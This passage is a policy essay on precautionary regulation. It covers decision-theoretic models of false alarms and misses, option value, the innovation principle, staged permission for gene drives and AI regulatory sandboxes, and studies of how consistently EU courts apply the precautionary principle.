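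### Stop, wait and go

If one error is much worse than the other, the cutoff moves so far that almost every system falls on the same side of it. Waiting for a test result is then pointless because no likely result would change the decision. Kaivanto calls the two extremes red and green. In the red zone the regulator restricts the technology at once, despite scientific uncertainty, and in the green zone it permits the technology at once. Between them is an amber zone, which Kaivanto calls "wait-and-monitor", where the evidence can still affect the decision.

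The regulator has to choose how close to certainty counts as red or green. In Kaivanto's illustration, the two shares in the right-hand columns of the table above must lie within a combined distance of 0.004 from 100 per cent for red, or from zero for green. With a 10 per cent prior, the zones are approximately:

| Test | Stop if | Go if |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0 | A miss costs over 9 times as much as a false alarm | A miss costs less than that |
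| d′ = 1 | A miss costs over 210 times as much | A false alarm costs over 2.6 times as much as a miss |
| d′ = 3 | A miss costs over 2.3 million times as much | A false alarm costs over 28,500 times as much |

The amber zone, where the test result determines the decision, is very wide when the test is good. A useless test leaves no amber zone, so the decision depends only on the prior probability of danger and the relative harm of false alarms and misses. This supports the common intuition that precaution matters most when science can't yet tell dangerous products from safe ones.

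The name "wait-and-monitor" is misleading, however. When d′ is 1 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a product falls in the amber zone, yet the regulator still restricts 97 per cent of harmless systems. A company that knew only that its product was in this zone would know very little about its chance of approval. Kaivanto suggests keeping products in the amber zone by testing them in sandboxes (supervised trials of limited size and length), which limit the possible harm.

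### Harm caused by the restriction

Kaivanto argues that a regulator can't estimate how bad its errors would be until it has named the measure it would take, because each measure has its own side effects. For example, when manufacturers phased out chlorofluorocarbons, they replaced them with one family of chemicals that had about a tenth of the ozone-depleting power and another that had none. But some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries.

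The substitutes also affected the climate. Chlorofluorocarbons warm the planet directly but also cool it by destroying ozone, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The substitutes have only about a fifth of the direct warming effect, but no cooling offsets it. A regulator who compared the chemicals only by their effect on ozone would have missed this warming, though it doesn't mean the phase-out was a mistake.

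In the model, dangers created by a restriction raise the cost of both false alarms and correct restrictions. For example, restricting an AI system might push its users to a substitute that does harm worth 5, a twentieth of the harm from a miss, whether or not the original was dangerous. The extra cost of a false alarm would then rise from 1 to 6, and the extra cost of a miss would fall from 100 to 95. With the weak test, the regulator's best policy would restrict 53 per cent of harmless systems, down from 97 per cent, and would catch 86 per cent of harmful ones.

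Sunstein's paralysis objection doesn't apply to this approach, because the regulator compares the risks. But companies still have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of whatever would replace their product, as they do under maximin.

### The value of waiting

A regulator can often postpone a decision and learn more, rather than deciding once and for all as assumed so far. Waiting is worth something when one of the choices can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They concluded that efficient control would generally restrict the activity to some extent. The extra value of keeping the choice open is known as quasi-option value, or option value.

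Suppose a new crop will spread after its release and nobody will be able to recall it. If it is harmless, it brings a benefit of 50 in its first five years and another 50 afterwards. If it is harmful, it still brings the first 50, but then causes a loss of 300. Five years of research would settle which it is. With a 20 per cent probability of harm, the regulator's options are worth:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
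|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 | 30 |
| Never release | No benefit or loss | 0 |
| Wait, then release if harmless | 0.8 × 50 | 40 |

A regulator choosing only between releasing and refusing the crop would release it, but waiting is better by 10, which is the option value. If waiting were impossible, the regulator should refuse the crop only when the probability of harm is above about 29 per cent, but the option to wait lowers the threshold for withholding release to about 17 per cent. Below that, the benefit lost during five years of waiting is worth more than the information gained.

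Waiting is valuable here only because of the research. If the probability of harm is still 20 per cent after five years, a release then has an expected value of −20, so the regulator will refuse it and the delay will have gained nothing. A government that imposes a moratorium without funding any research can't use option value to defend it.

Irreversibility can also count against precaution. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that a country may commit resources to controlling global warming that it can't recover if the danger proves smaller than expected. Delay, meanwhile, lets any real warming get worse. Both choices close off options, so the regulator has to compare the two losses.

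Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice. The same OECD handbook describes research on Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than how the forests were valued, including their worth to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. Respondents valued being able to wait a year and learn more at over 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay for the cleanup. Neither result gives a regulator a figure to use for a new chemical or AI system.

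### When more uncertainty justifies more restraint

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* that when scientists expect to learn more, a regulator should be more cautious today only if people have certain attitudes to risk. They compared two societies that consume something that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that grows with the total consumed over two periods. Both have the same beliefs about the danger today, but only one expects research to change those beliefs before the second period. In the paper's terms, that society faces more scientific uncertainty.

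The prospect of research has two opposite effects on the society's current consumption. Better information will help the society choose its later consumption well, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. But its later consumption will vary with the findings, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today. The second effect is stronger only if absolute prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. If v is the value of consumption, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″, and the condition is P > 2A.

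In a standard special case, the value of an extra unit of consumption is c^(−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition P > 2A holds only when γ is below 1. This means that when consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit must fall by less than half. Gollier and colleagues reported estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, a range too wide to establish whether the condition holds.

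In their simulations, the effect of better information depends heavily on γ. With γ at 0.5, the prospect of better information cut the best level of consumption today from 10 units to 4, or to below 2 if the society could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed naturally. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, the prospect of better information increased consumption today. With γ at exactly 1, which many climate models assumed, it made no difference unless irreversibility came into play.

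For more general attitudes to risk, one can always construct one case in which better information calls for restraint and another in which it calls for the opposite. Gollier and Treich judged that the advice to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis". The crop example is still sound, since it compares expected values for one decision, but a legislature can't turn it into a general rule that more uncertainty requires more restraint. The analysis also starts from a probability for each level of damage, so it doesn't cover deep uncertainty.

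### Weak and strong innovation principles

Companies worried about losing the benefits of new technology proposed their own principle in 2013, when the European Risk Forum, an industry group, wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions to suggest an innovation principle. Under this principle, whenever officials consider a policy or regulation, its impact on innovation should be "assessed and addressed". The principle has no basis in EU law, according to the OECD, though many policy documents refer to it.

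The two verbs allow very different readings. On the weak reading, officials must count lost innovation as part of the harm of a false alarm, which a full calculation would require anyway. On the strong reading, "addressed" means that officials must prevent any harm to innovation. This gives false alarms infinite weight, so the cutoff rises without limit and the regulator permits everything. A strong precautionary principle that demands proof of safety gives misses infinite weight, so the regulator permits nothing.

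Kaivanto concludes that only the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. This is correct, but largely because of how the weak forms are defined. Both mean "count all the costs", so they describe the same calculation, although people who accept both can still disagree about every number in it.

Both readings have appeared in policy debates. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI, which Kaivanto classes as a strong version. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act* (2025) asked the EU to make the innovation principle the guideline for its digital regulation. The European Commission's web page *European Innovation Act*, written before it drafted the law, suggested an "innovation stress test" for new legislation.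 The test is closer to the weak version because it would require an assessment without determining the result. The Commission proposed the Act on 9 September 2026, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission proposes new European Innovation Act* (2026) describes the Act's aim as helping innovative companies find finance and grow across borders.

### Permission by default

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that the law should generally allow people to experiment with new AI products without asking permission. He would place the burden of proof on critics, who would have to demonstrate a serious risk using a cost-benefit analysis.

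Thierer's main argument is that engineers improve products by seeing how they fail, so a regulator who blocks a product also blocks that knowledge. The loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from something that was never built. He adds that precautionary rules can miss real dangers as well as restrict harmless products, because many faults appear only in use. Algorithms change constantly, so officials who approve one version may know little about the next.

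He also doubts that legislatures will keep strict rules up to date. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated. In his view the law already has better tools for dealing with harm after it occurs, including lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

Thierer does accept some precaution. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test, and that police use of certain profiling algorithms may too.

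In terms of Kaivanto's model, Thierer assumes that few innovations are harmful and that people can correct most misses easily. This is very plausible for a photo editor or a translation tool, where a regulator who demanded proof of safety would do more harm than good. His case is weaker where harm is irreversible, because later lawsuits can't repair it. His test for extreme controls is also unclear, because its list of conditions ends with "or" and he doesn't explain how many must hold. If a harm had to be highly probable, the test would exclude the example with a 10 per cent prior, where a miss would do enough harm to justify restricting nearly every system.

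Learning from use can also be too slow. The European Environment Agency, as cited by the OECD, observes that by the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, companies have often modified the technology and can claim that the new version is safe. In most of the agency's historical cases, harm became more widespread before there was proof. Constant change weakens the case for approving each version in advance, as Thierer argues, but it also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

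Under permission by default, a company can easily predict whether it may launch a product. It can less easily predict whether it will be held liable later, because a court applying a standard such as negligence decides what the company should have done only after somebody has been hurt. A small company might prefer a strict published threshold to the risk of a lawsuit it can't afford.

### Disputed priors and costs

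The most serious objection to weighing errors is that nobody knows the numbers for a new technology. Suppose a worried analyst assumes a 10 per cent prior of harm and a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, while an optimistic one assumes a 1 per cent prior and equal costs. Both use the formula correctly:

| | Harmless systems restricted | Harmful systems restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Worried analyst, d′ = 1 | 97% | 99.8% |
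| Optimistic analyst, d′ = 1 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Worried analyst, d′ = 3 | 24% | 99% |
| Optimistic analyst, d′ = 3 | 0.1% | 49% |

With the weak test, their assumptions almost completely determine the result. The strong test narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The optimist still lets through half of the harmful systems. Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups will contest the costs and even the distributions of the scores. People who have lost trust in the science behave as if d′ were 0, so each group follows its own view of the costs. Society then divides between people who would ban the technology and people who would lift restrictions on it.

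Estimating d′ is itself difficult. Researchers can measure how well a medical test works by trying it on patients known to be healthy or ill. For a new kind of AI system, they may have no confirmed examples of the harm they fear, so they also have to guess how well a test for it works.

Supporters can reply that officials who refuse to state these numbers still act as if they had chosen some. An official who permits a system with a 5 per cent chance of causing harm has implicitly assumed that a miss is at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Writing the assumption down doesn't make it correct, but it lets a company or a citizen challenge it, which is better than leaving the judgement unexplained.

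The calculation may leave out some harms. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will underestimate the drawbacks of unfamiliar options. The paper proposes giving some weight to unlisted outcomes. For example, if the known outcomes favour a new product by 95 and surprises have a weight of 5 per cent, the familiar option is better only if surprises would make the new product worse by more than 1,900. The regulator still has to choose the weight and put a bound on losses it can't describe.

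Kaivanto's model requires finite losses, so it can't represent the view of Taleb and colleagues that no benefit makes up for ruin. It can represent a very large loss, but then a small change in the assumed probability of that loss may determine whether the regulator stops the technology.

Kaivanto also recognises that the model doesn't work for general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for an open-ended range of purposes, including criminal ones. No regulator could list all those uses and the consequences of being wrong about each. A regulator could come much closer for a system that only reads chest X-rays, because doctors know what a missed tumour and an unnecessary biopsy do to a patient.

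## Staged permission and scheduled revision

A regulator that can't quantify its possible errors can first permit a technology on a scale small enough that the harm from a mistake would be tolerable, then use the results to decide whether to permit more. Advocates of this approach would fix the revision procedure in advance but let the content of the rule change. Firms would then know when officials will next review the rule and what evidence they will use, but not what the rule will require afterwards.

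Simple arithmetic supports expanding use in stages. Suppose 300 people try a new device and nobody is harmed. The regulator can then be 95 per cent confident that the device harms fewer than about 1 user in 100, because at that rate 300 people would escape harm only 5 per cent of the time. If the next stage admits 3,000 people, then even at that upper limit about 30 of them would be harmed. If nobody is harmed, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000, and a third stage of 30,000 people again puts the expected number harmed at no more than about 30. The argument assumes that harm appears quickly and strikes people independently, so it fails for a slow poison and for anything that could hurt everyone at once.

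### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports a search for American programmes that revise their rules as knowledge improves. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining an existing rule from scratch and make an organised effort to gather new evidence for that purpose. Five of the 32 candidates qualified, covering air quality, air safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six of the rejected candidates were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. The search was informal, so it may have missed some successes.

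The US standard for particles in the air is a good example of scheduled revision. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. For each review, the agency's scientists summarise the research on a pollutant and an outside committee checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a change only after that check. The early particle standard was aimed at visible black smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later set a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform later reviews.

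McCray and colleagues cite estimates that particle control accounts for roughly two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. They could not show that the EPA would have kept the old standard without the schedule, but the schedule gave researchers and their funders a date to work towards.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also studied the effects of its past rules and published a series of reports. But the staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case where the agency had used a report to adjust a rule. Leaving the rules alone may have been right if the studies showed that they worked. The weakness was that nobody had to decide after a study whether to keep or change the rule.

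### Review intervals and expiry dates

How often officials should review a rule depends on how fast the technology changes. In the earlier illustration with similar products, case-by-case judgement had a mean squared error of 9, and a fixed threshold started at 5. Suppose each review brings the threshold back to within 1 unit of the average right threshold, which then drifts away at g units a year. The rule's error t years after a review is 4 + (1 + gt)². Averaged over the whole interval between reviews, it comes to:

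| Drift | Review every 2 years | Review every 5 years | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 units a year | 5.7 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 1 unit a year | 8.3 | 18.3 | 9 |

A five-year review cycle is good enough for the slow technology. For the fast one, the rule beats judgement only if officials review it at least about every 27 months, which gives firms much less time to plan.

The legislature must also decide what happens if nobody acts by the due date. A review clause requires officials to re-examine the rule but leaves it in force if they don't, while a sunset clause ends the rule unless somebody renews it. Congress's suspension of the saccharin ban worked like a sunset clause because it needed repeated renewal. European pesticide approvals also expire, so glyphosate needed renewal in 2023.

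An expiry date means that delay hurts whoever needs the renewal. A manufacturer whose permission will expire has a strong reason to produce its evidence on time. If a restriction will expire instead, the people who want protection have to produce the evidence, and they often have less money for research. A precautionary legislature would therefore put expiry dates on permissions and review dates on restrictions, though this makes an outdated restriction more likely to survive.

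### The phases for gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against disease-carrying mosquitoes and invasive species. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Gene Drives on the Horizon*, which supported further research but found too little evidence to justify releasing any gene-drive organism. The committee recommended testing in phases, with researchers setting the criteria for each phase before they begin.

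The criteria differ from study to study. The committee's phases are in the first two columns below, and the last column gives invented criteria for a drive meant to remove foreign mice from an island:

| Phase | Work | Evidence that could open the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Preparation | Plan the research and consult those affected | Reviewers approve the containment plan, and poison or traps would do worse |
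| 1. Laboratory | Build the drive and breed the mice in secure cages | The drive stays stable for 20 generations |
| 2. Field research | Test the mice under confinement outdoors | No mouse escapes, and the drive does not enter related species |
| 3. Staged release | Release mice on one remote island, then on others | Numbers fall as predicted, and no modified mouse appears elsewhere |
| 4. Surveillance | Monitor the islands for long-term effects | None, as this is the last phase |

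If the mice miss a criterion, the researchers can go back a phase or abandon the project. Some of the committee's members and staff defended the scheme in *Science* later that year. Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues described it in *Technology Governance* as a route with "off ramps rather than barricades". They expected it to halt some projects, but argued that it was meant to set the conditions under which research could succeed. They also wanted public consultation and an ecological risk assessment before any release.

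Staged permission answers the complaint that precaution demands impossible certainty, because each phase needs only enough evidence to justify the next. It is less helpful to a laboratory that wants to know the standard in advance. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that the committee set no general performance requirements, for example on how stable a drive must be. A laboratory therefore knows the order of the phases from the start, but learns which tests it must pass only once they have been agreed for its project. Regulators would also need to approve the criteria before the results come in, because researchers could otherwise choose criteria they knew their mice would meet.

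### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox applies staged permission to one company's product. The regulator admits the company for a limited trial, sometimes relaxes certain rules for it, and monitors the results. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the model for financial technology in the mid-2010s, and governments have since extended it to AI.

Vietnam sets exact limits on AI trials in its regulatory sandbox. According to Việt Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, a decree in force since 1 May 2026 requires each participant to hold a certificate. The certificate specifies the area, duration and scale of the trial, and the circumstances in which officials may suspend or end it. A company that completes the trial gains no automatic right to deploy its system.

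Under Chapter VI of the EU AI Act, the company and the regulator agree a written plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods of the trial, which may take place in real-world conditions. At the end, the regulator records the activities and results in an exit report. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes this report as a way to speed up access to the market. The report is not a certificate, and Computertrends' article on the Czech plans, *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*, explains that the result doesn't replace a declaration of conformity and that participants remain responsible for obeying the law.

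### The state of the AI Act's sandboxes

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared with other states, in operation by 2 August 2027. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's research service showing that in August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had a sandbox running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans.

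The EU then postponed the deadline by a year in its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The amendments also allow the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open a sandbox at EU level.

Companies had to wait until 10 November 2026 for the Commission to adopt the detailed rules, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. To be admitted, a provider must show that its system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially since it went on sale, according to the Greek news report Newmoney's *ΕΕ*. Small firms and start-ups get priority and pay no fees for the support services.

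In December the member states also agreed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports that it calls for clear conditions on eligibility, liability and exit, and for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm. Common rules for AI sandboxes now exist, but many countries still have no sandbox that companies can apply to.

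### Specific applications and general-purpose models

In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox keeps a product in the wait-and-monitor zone by limiting the harm that can result if regulators miss a hazard. This works only if officials know which errors to look for, as they would when testing chest X-ray software in a few hospitals.

Kaivanto thinks a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for that. Careless and criminal users may use the model in ways the developer never intended, and people can run some models on their own computers in any country. A trial with a few hundred cooperative users would reveal little about such misuse. He claims that sandboxes for these models would need a different justification, not that they are impossible.

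Vietnam and the European Union set different limits from his. Vietnam's scheme accepts generative AI models, and the European Union's AI Office may admit certain systems built on general-purpose models. A sandbox could still help the developer of such a system work out which legal duties apply, but a successful trial would be weak evidence that the underlying model is safe regardless of who uses it.

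### Harm during the trial

The first people to try a product carry a risk on behalf of everyone who uses it later. Tran (2025), in *Who Foots the Bill?*, found that sandboxes generally leave liability with the participating firm and rarely specify whether the government shares it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, providers are liable for damage their experiments cause to third parties.

A person injured during a sandbox trial may struggle to get compensation. Where compensation depends on fault, the person usually has to show that the firm broke a duty, which is harder if the regulator had relaxed that duty for the trial. An AI system may be too opaque for anyone to prove what caused the injury, and a start-up may not have the money to pay. Companies may also choose the country with the loosest sandbox, a practice known as "sandbox shopping".

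Tran supports sandboxes and proposes a state-backed fund that would compensate victims without proof of fault, as some countries do for vaccine injuries. Tran argues that a government that supervises an experiment shares responsibility for it. Defenders of staged permission can add that a full launch would have exposed far more people to the same defect. Together, these points are a good answer for injuries that money can compensate and that stop when the trial stops.

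Staged permission doesn't solve the problem of a gene drive that escapes from the first island where it is released, because researchers may be unable to recall it. Kaebnick and colleagues suggest that regulators might demand a high level of assurance that a drive will stay within a limited area. That assurance would have to come from cages, confined trials and models, so regulators would still have to make the most important decision before anyone has seen the drive in the wild. For technologies that can spread by themselves, staging reduces the uncertainty before release but can't keep the release small.

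### Late and captured reviews

Even in the air quality programme, McCray and colleagues' best example, the EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline for reviews. It began several only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. In the nutrition programme, scientists revised the recommended intakes for people about every five years until their core funding ended in 1995. Since then, they have had to find sponsors for each review.

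Defenders reply that a statutory deadline at least gives outsiders something to enforce. The EPA eventually reviewed all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others, whereas McCray and colleagues found no sign that agencies had kept the review promises they made in policy statements. The researchers also suggest that five years may have been too short for the science. That is plausible for air pollution, but it would be a poor excuse for late reviews in a field where the right threshold changes quickly.

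A punctual review can still go wrong if the regulated industry controls it. To prevent this, all five successful programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the advice of the accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress responded in 1975 by making the board independent. The board has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

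That record is impressive, though the recommendations that authorities rejected may include the most expensive ones. Separation protects the account of the evidence better than the decision. In a 2019 talk, *The Case for Proactive and Adaptive Consideration of Risks and Benefits*, Oye warned that conflicts of interest, inertia and prior beliefs also distort experts' scientific assessments, and suggested considering adversarial methods as well as neutral panels. An AI company that revises its own safety policy lacks even this separation unless it brings in outsiders.

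### Planning beyond the next review

Scheduled revision is meant to make change predictable, but firms may care more about what a rule will require than about when it will change. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a badly designed rule to one that changes and upsets their plans. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the AI Act, arguing that its built-in experimentation makes the regulatory environment less stable.

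Suppose a factory costs 50 million euros and would earn 8 million a year for ten years. Officials will review the rule after five years and may then ban the product. By then the factory will have earned only 40 million, so a cautious investor may refuse to build it. If the law instead guarantees two years' notice of any change, the factory will earn at least 56 million whatever the review decides, and the investor can go ahead.

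Defenders of scheduled revision can also point out that rules without a review date change too. Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause after 38 years, and water companies faced three different figures for chloroform in eight years. With a schedule, firms at least know when to expect a change, provided the legislature keeps to it. During the Digital Omnibus negotiations, Ireland called for "fixed predictable timeline extensions" to give everyone legal certainty, according to comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026). The final law does set fixed dates, but a company that had prepared for the old dates learned only weeks before them that it had more time.

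If the review of the factory's product uncovers a serious danger, the guaranteed notice period keeps the product on sale for two more years. A legislature could reserve an emergency power to stop sales at once, but the investor would then have to estimate how likely officials were to use it.

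## How consistent and how accurate precautionary regulation has been

An investor trying to predict how officials will use an emergency power can look at how they have used precaution before. Critics of the precautionary principle claim that discretion has led to arbitrary decisions and many false alarms. Defenders reply that officials usually had good reasons, and that missed hazards have been more common and worse than false alarms. Several researchers have tested these claims by counting cases, and their results depend heavily on which cases they counted.

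### Sixty decisions by the EU courts

Marchant and Mossman (2005), in *Arbitrary and Capricious*, examined EU court decisions to test whether the precautionary principle is applied arbitrarily. They reasoned that a regulator can cite precaution without explaining it, but a court must give reasons when somebody challenges the decision. They found 60 decisions up to February 2004 that mentioned the principle. They classed its role as major if it expressly affected the judgment or was one of a party's main arguments.

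| Role of the principle | Decisions | Decided on the merits | Won by the side relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Minor | 46 | 34 | 25 |

Only one of the 60, the *Artegodan* judgment on withdrawn medicines, tried to define the principle. The others used various tests for when it applies. In one case, Denmark had banned a cranberry drink because of its vitamin C. The Advocate General, a senior lawyer who advises the court before it rules, thought a "plausible" risk to health was enough to justify the ban. The Court of Justice required a "real risk" supported by the latest scientific data, and ruled against Denmark.

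Marchant and Mossman also compared how the EU courts treated beef and antibiotics. In 1999 the Commission lifted the ban it had imposed on British beef because of mad cow disease. France kept its own ban because its food safety agency still saw a plausible risk, and the Court of Justice ruled against France. In *Pfizer*, however, judges upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic, although the official scientific committee had not advised withdrawing it. Marchant and Mossman concluded that judges applied the principle without consistent criteria, to reach outcomes they had already chosen.

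A simpler explanation for these two cases is that the judges left the decision to the EU institution responsible for it. The study's appendix can be used to check whether this holds more widely. Of the 14 major decisions, five are opinions by Advocates General and one is an interim order, leaving eight final judgments. The side relying on precaution won three of the eight, but the EU institution's position prevailed in six. The two exceptions are *Artegodan* and *Fornasar*, a case about hazardous waste.

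Some of the minor cases fit the same pattern. Residents of French Polynesia invoked precaution against nuclear tests that the Commission had allowed, and a leading specialist in a blood disease invoked it against the approval of a drug. Both lost. Always predicting that the institution would win would have been fairly accurate, although it is easy to find a pattern in eight judgments after reading them. If the pattern is real, the courts were more consistent than Marchant and Mossman thought, but a company would still have to predict what the institution will do.

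### Fair notice and the *Fornasar* case

*Fornasar* is the most troubling of these cases for anyone who values predictability. An EU directive defined hazardous waste as any waste on a published EU list, plus any other waste that a member state had classed as hazardous because of certain dangerous properties. A state that added a waste had to notify the Commission. According to Marchant and Mossman, Italian authorities tried to prosecute a company over waste that neither the EU list nor Italy's own rules covered.

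The Commission wanted to keep to the lists. The Advocate General argued that a closed list went against the precautionary principle because it stopped authorities from acting against risks not specified beforehand. In 2000 the Court of Justice held that the directive did not prevent member states, including their courts, from classing more wastes as hazardous, as long as they told the Commission afterwards. Marchant and Mossman object that this violates fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before the state punishes them.

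The Advocate General was right that no list can include a danger nobody has thought of, but a state can protect the public from an unlisted waste without punishing the company that already holds it. It could order the company to store the waste safely from the day officials class it as hazardous, and prosecute only for breaches after that date. The authorities would keep most of their flexibility, and the company would know what the law required before it could commit an offence. The case shows that precaution can override a published list, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

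### Why a win rate can't measure consistency

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supported Marchant and Mossman's research and paid for their student assistants. This support is a reason to check the study carefully, but the study's weaknesses don't depend on who funded it.

The first weakness is that the 14 major decisions come from only ten separate disputes, two of which concern the same French ban on British beef. In the Danish vitamin case, the Advocate General's opinion counts as a win for precaution and the judgment as a loss, so a disagreement that the court resolved looks like inconsistency. Among the minor cases, nine of the 25 wins concern one group of obesity drugs.

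Marchant and Mossman emphasize that the precautionary side won 74 per cent of the cases in which the principle played a minor role but only 50 per cent of those in which it played a major one. If the principle's role had no effect on who won, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes the decisions are independent, but many of them overlap, so the evidence is even weaker.

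More fundamentally, an even split doesn't show arbitrariness, because people tend to go to court when the outcome is in doubt. A perfectly consistent court could find for each side half the time, and so could one that decided at random. To tell them apart, a researcher has to say which decisions a consistent court would have reached, which Marchant and Mossman never do. They also count a case as a loss for precaution even when the court decided it on other grounds, as in *Artegodan*, where the judges held that the Commission had no power to withdraw the medicines.

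Later writers still disagree about how well the courts supervise precaution. Paskalev reads *Pfizer* as a strict review of whether the institutions' reasoning was valid, which left them flexible but stopped them from acting arbitrarily. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011) criticises a later ruling in which the court looked briefly at a mixture of scientific evidence without checking whether the Commission had followed the proper steps. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* concludes that courts can hardly do justice to the principle, so its application will depend on regulators and legislators. Donati, in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law*, treats the variety of definitions and uses as a feature of the principle and proposes an interpretation based on diversity.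 This describes the law reasonably well, but it gives a company no way to tell whether a difference between decisions is justified or arbitrary.

In *Multi-case review of the application of the precautionary principle in European Union law*, Garnett and Parsons (2016) used the European Commission's guidance as their benchmark. According to Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle*, the pesticide manufacturer Syngenta invited them to do the work but insisted on their academic freedom. The guidance is a sensible benchmark for procedure but less useful for judging outcomes, since two opposite decisions could both comply with it.

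Researchers could measure consistency more directly by giving the same file to several panels of officials who can't consult one another. The spread of their decisions would be an estimate of s, the scatter in officials' judgement in the earlier illustration. To measure predictability, they could ask experienced lawyers to forecast real decisions and record how often they were right. Both tests should include decisions that nobody challenged in court, since the disputed ones are probably the hardest to predict. For a new technology, the panels would also have to work with evidence as limited as officials would have in practice.

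### Titanium dioxide and the limits of judicial review

A recent dispute over titanium dioxide shows how closely judges now check the evidence. In 2016 the French health and safety agency proposed that the EU classify the substance, a white pigment used in paints, medicines, food and toys, as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. In 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the material consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

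Manufacturers, importers and users challenged the classification, and the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) annulled it in November 2022. It found that the Commission had made a manifest error in accepting a scientific study as reliable. One issue was the density of the particles, which tend to clump together. A clump contains empty space, so it takes up more room than solid material of the same weight. If half of each clump were empty, the dust would fill twice the volume calculated from the density of the solid.

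France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* reports that in February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the judges upheld it on 1 August because the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors when it assessed the study. They did so despite finding that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the committee had used a suitable density, which was a scientific question.

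The distinction is reasonable in principle, since a judge can notice that a committee ignored clumping without knowing what density it should have used. It is hard to apply in practice, because a judge needs some scientific understanding to know that clumping is relevant. The campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling contradictory in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification* and expects it to encourage more challenges by industry. Bailleux has nearly the opposite concern, that the Court of Justice relied on conceptual distinctions because it was reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

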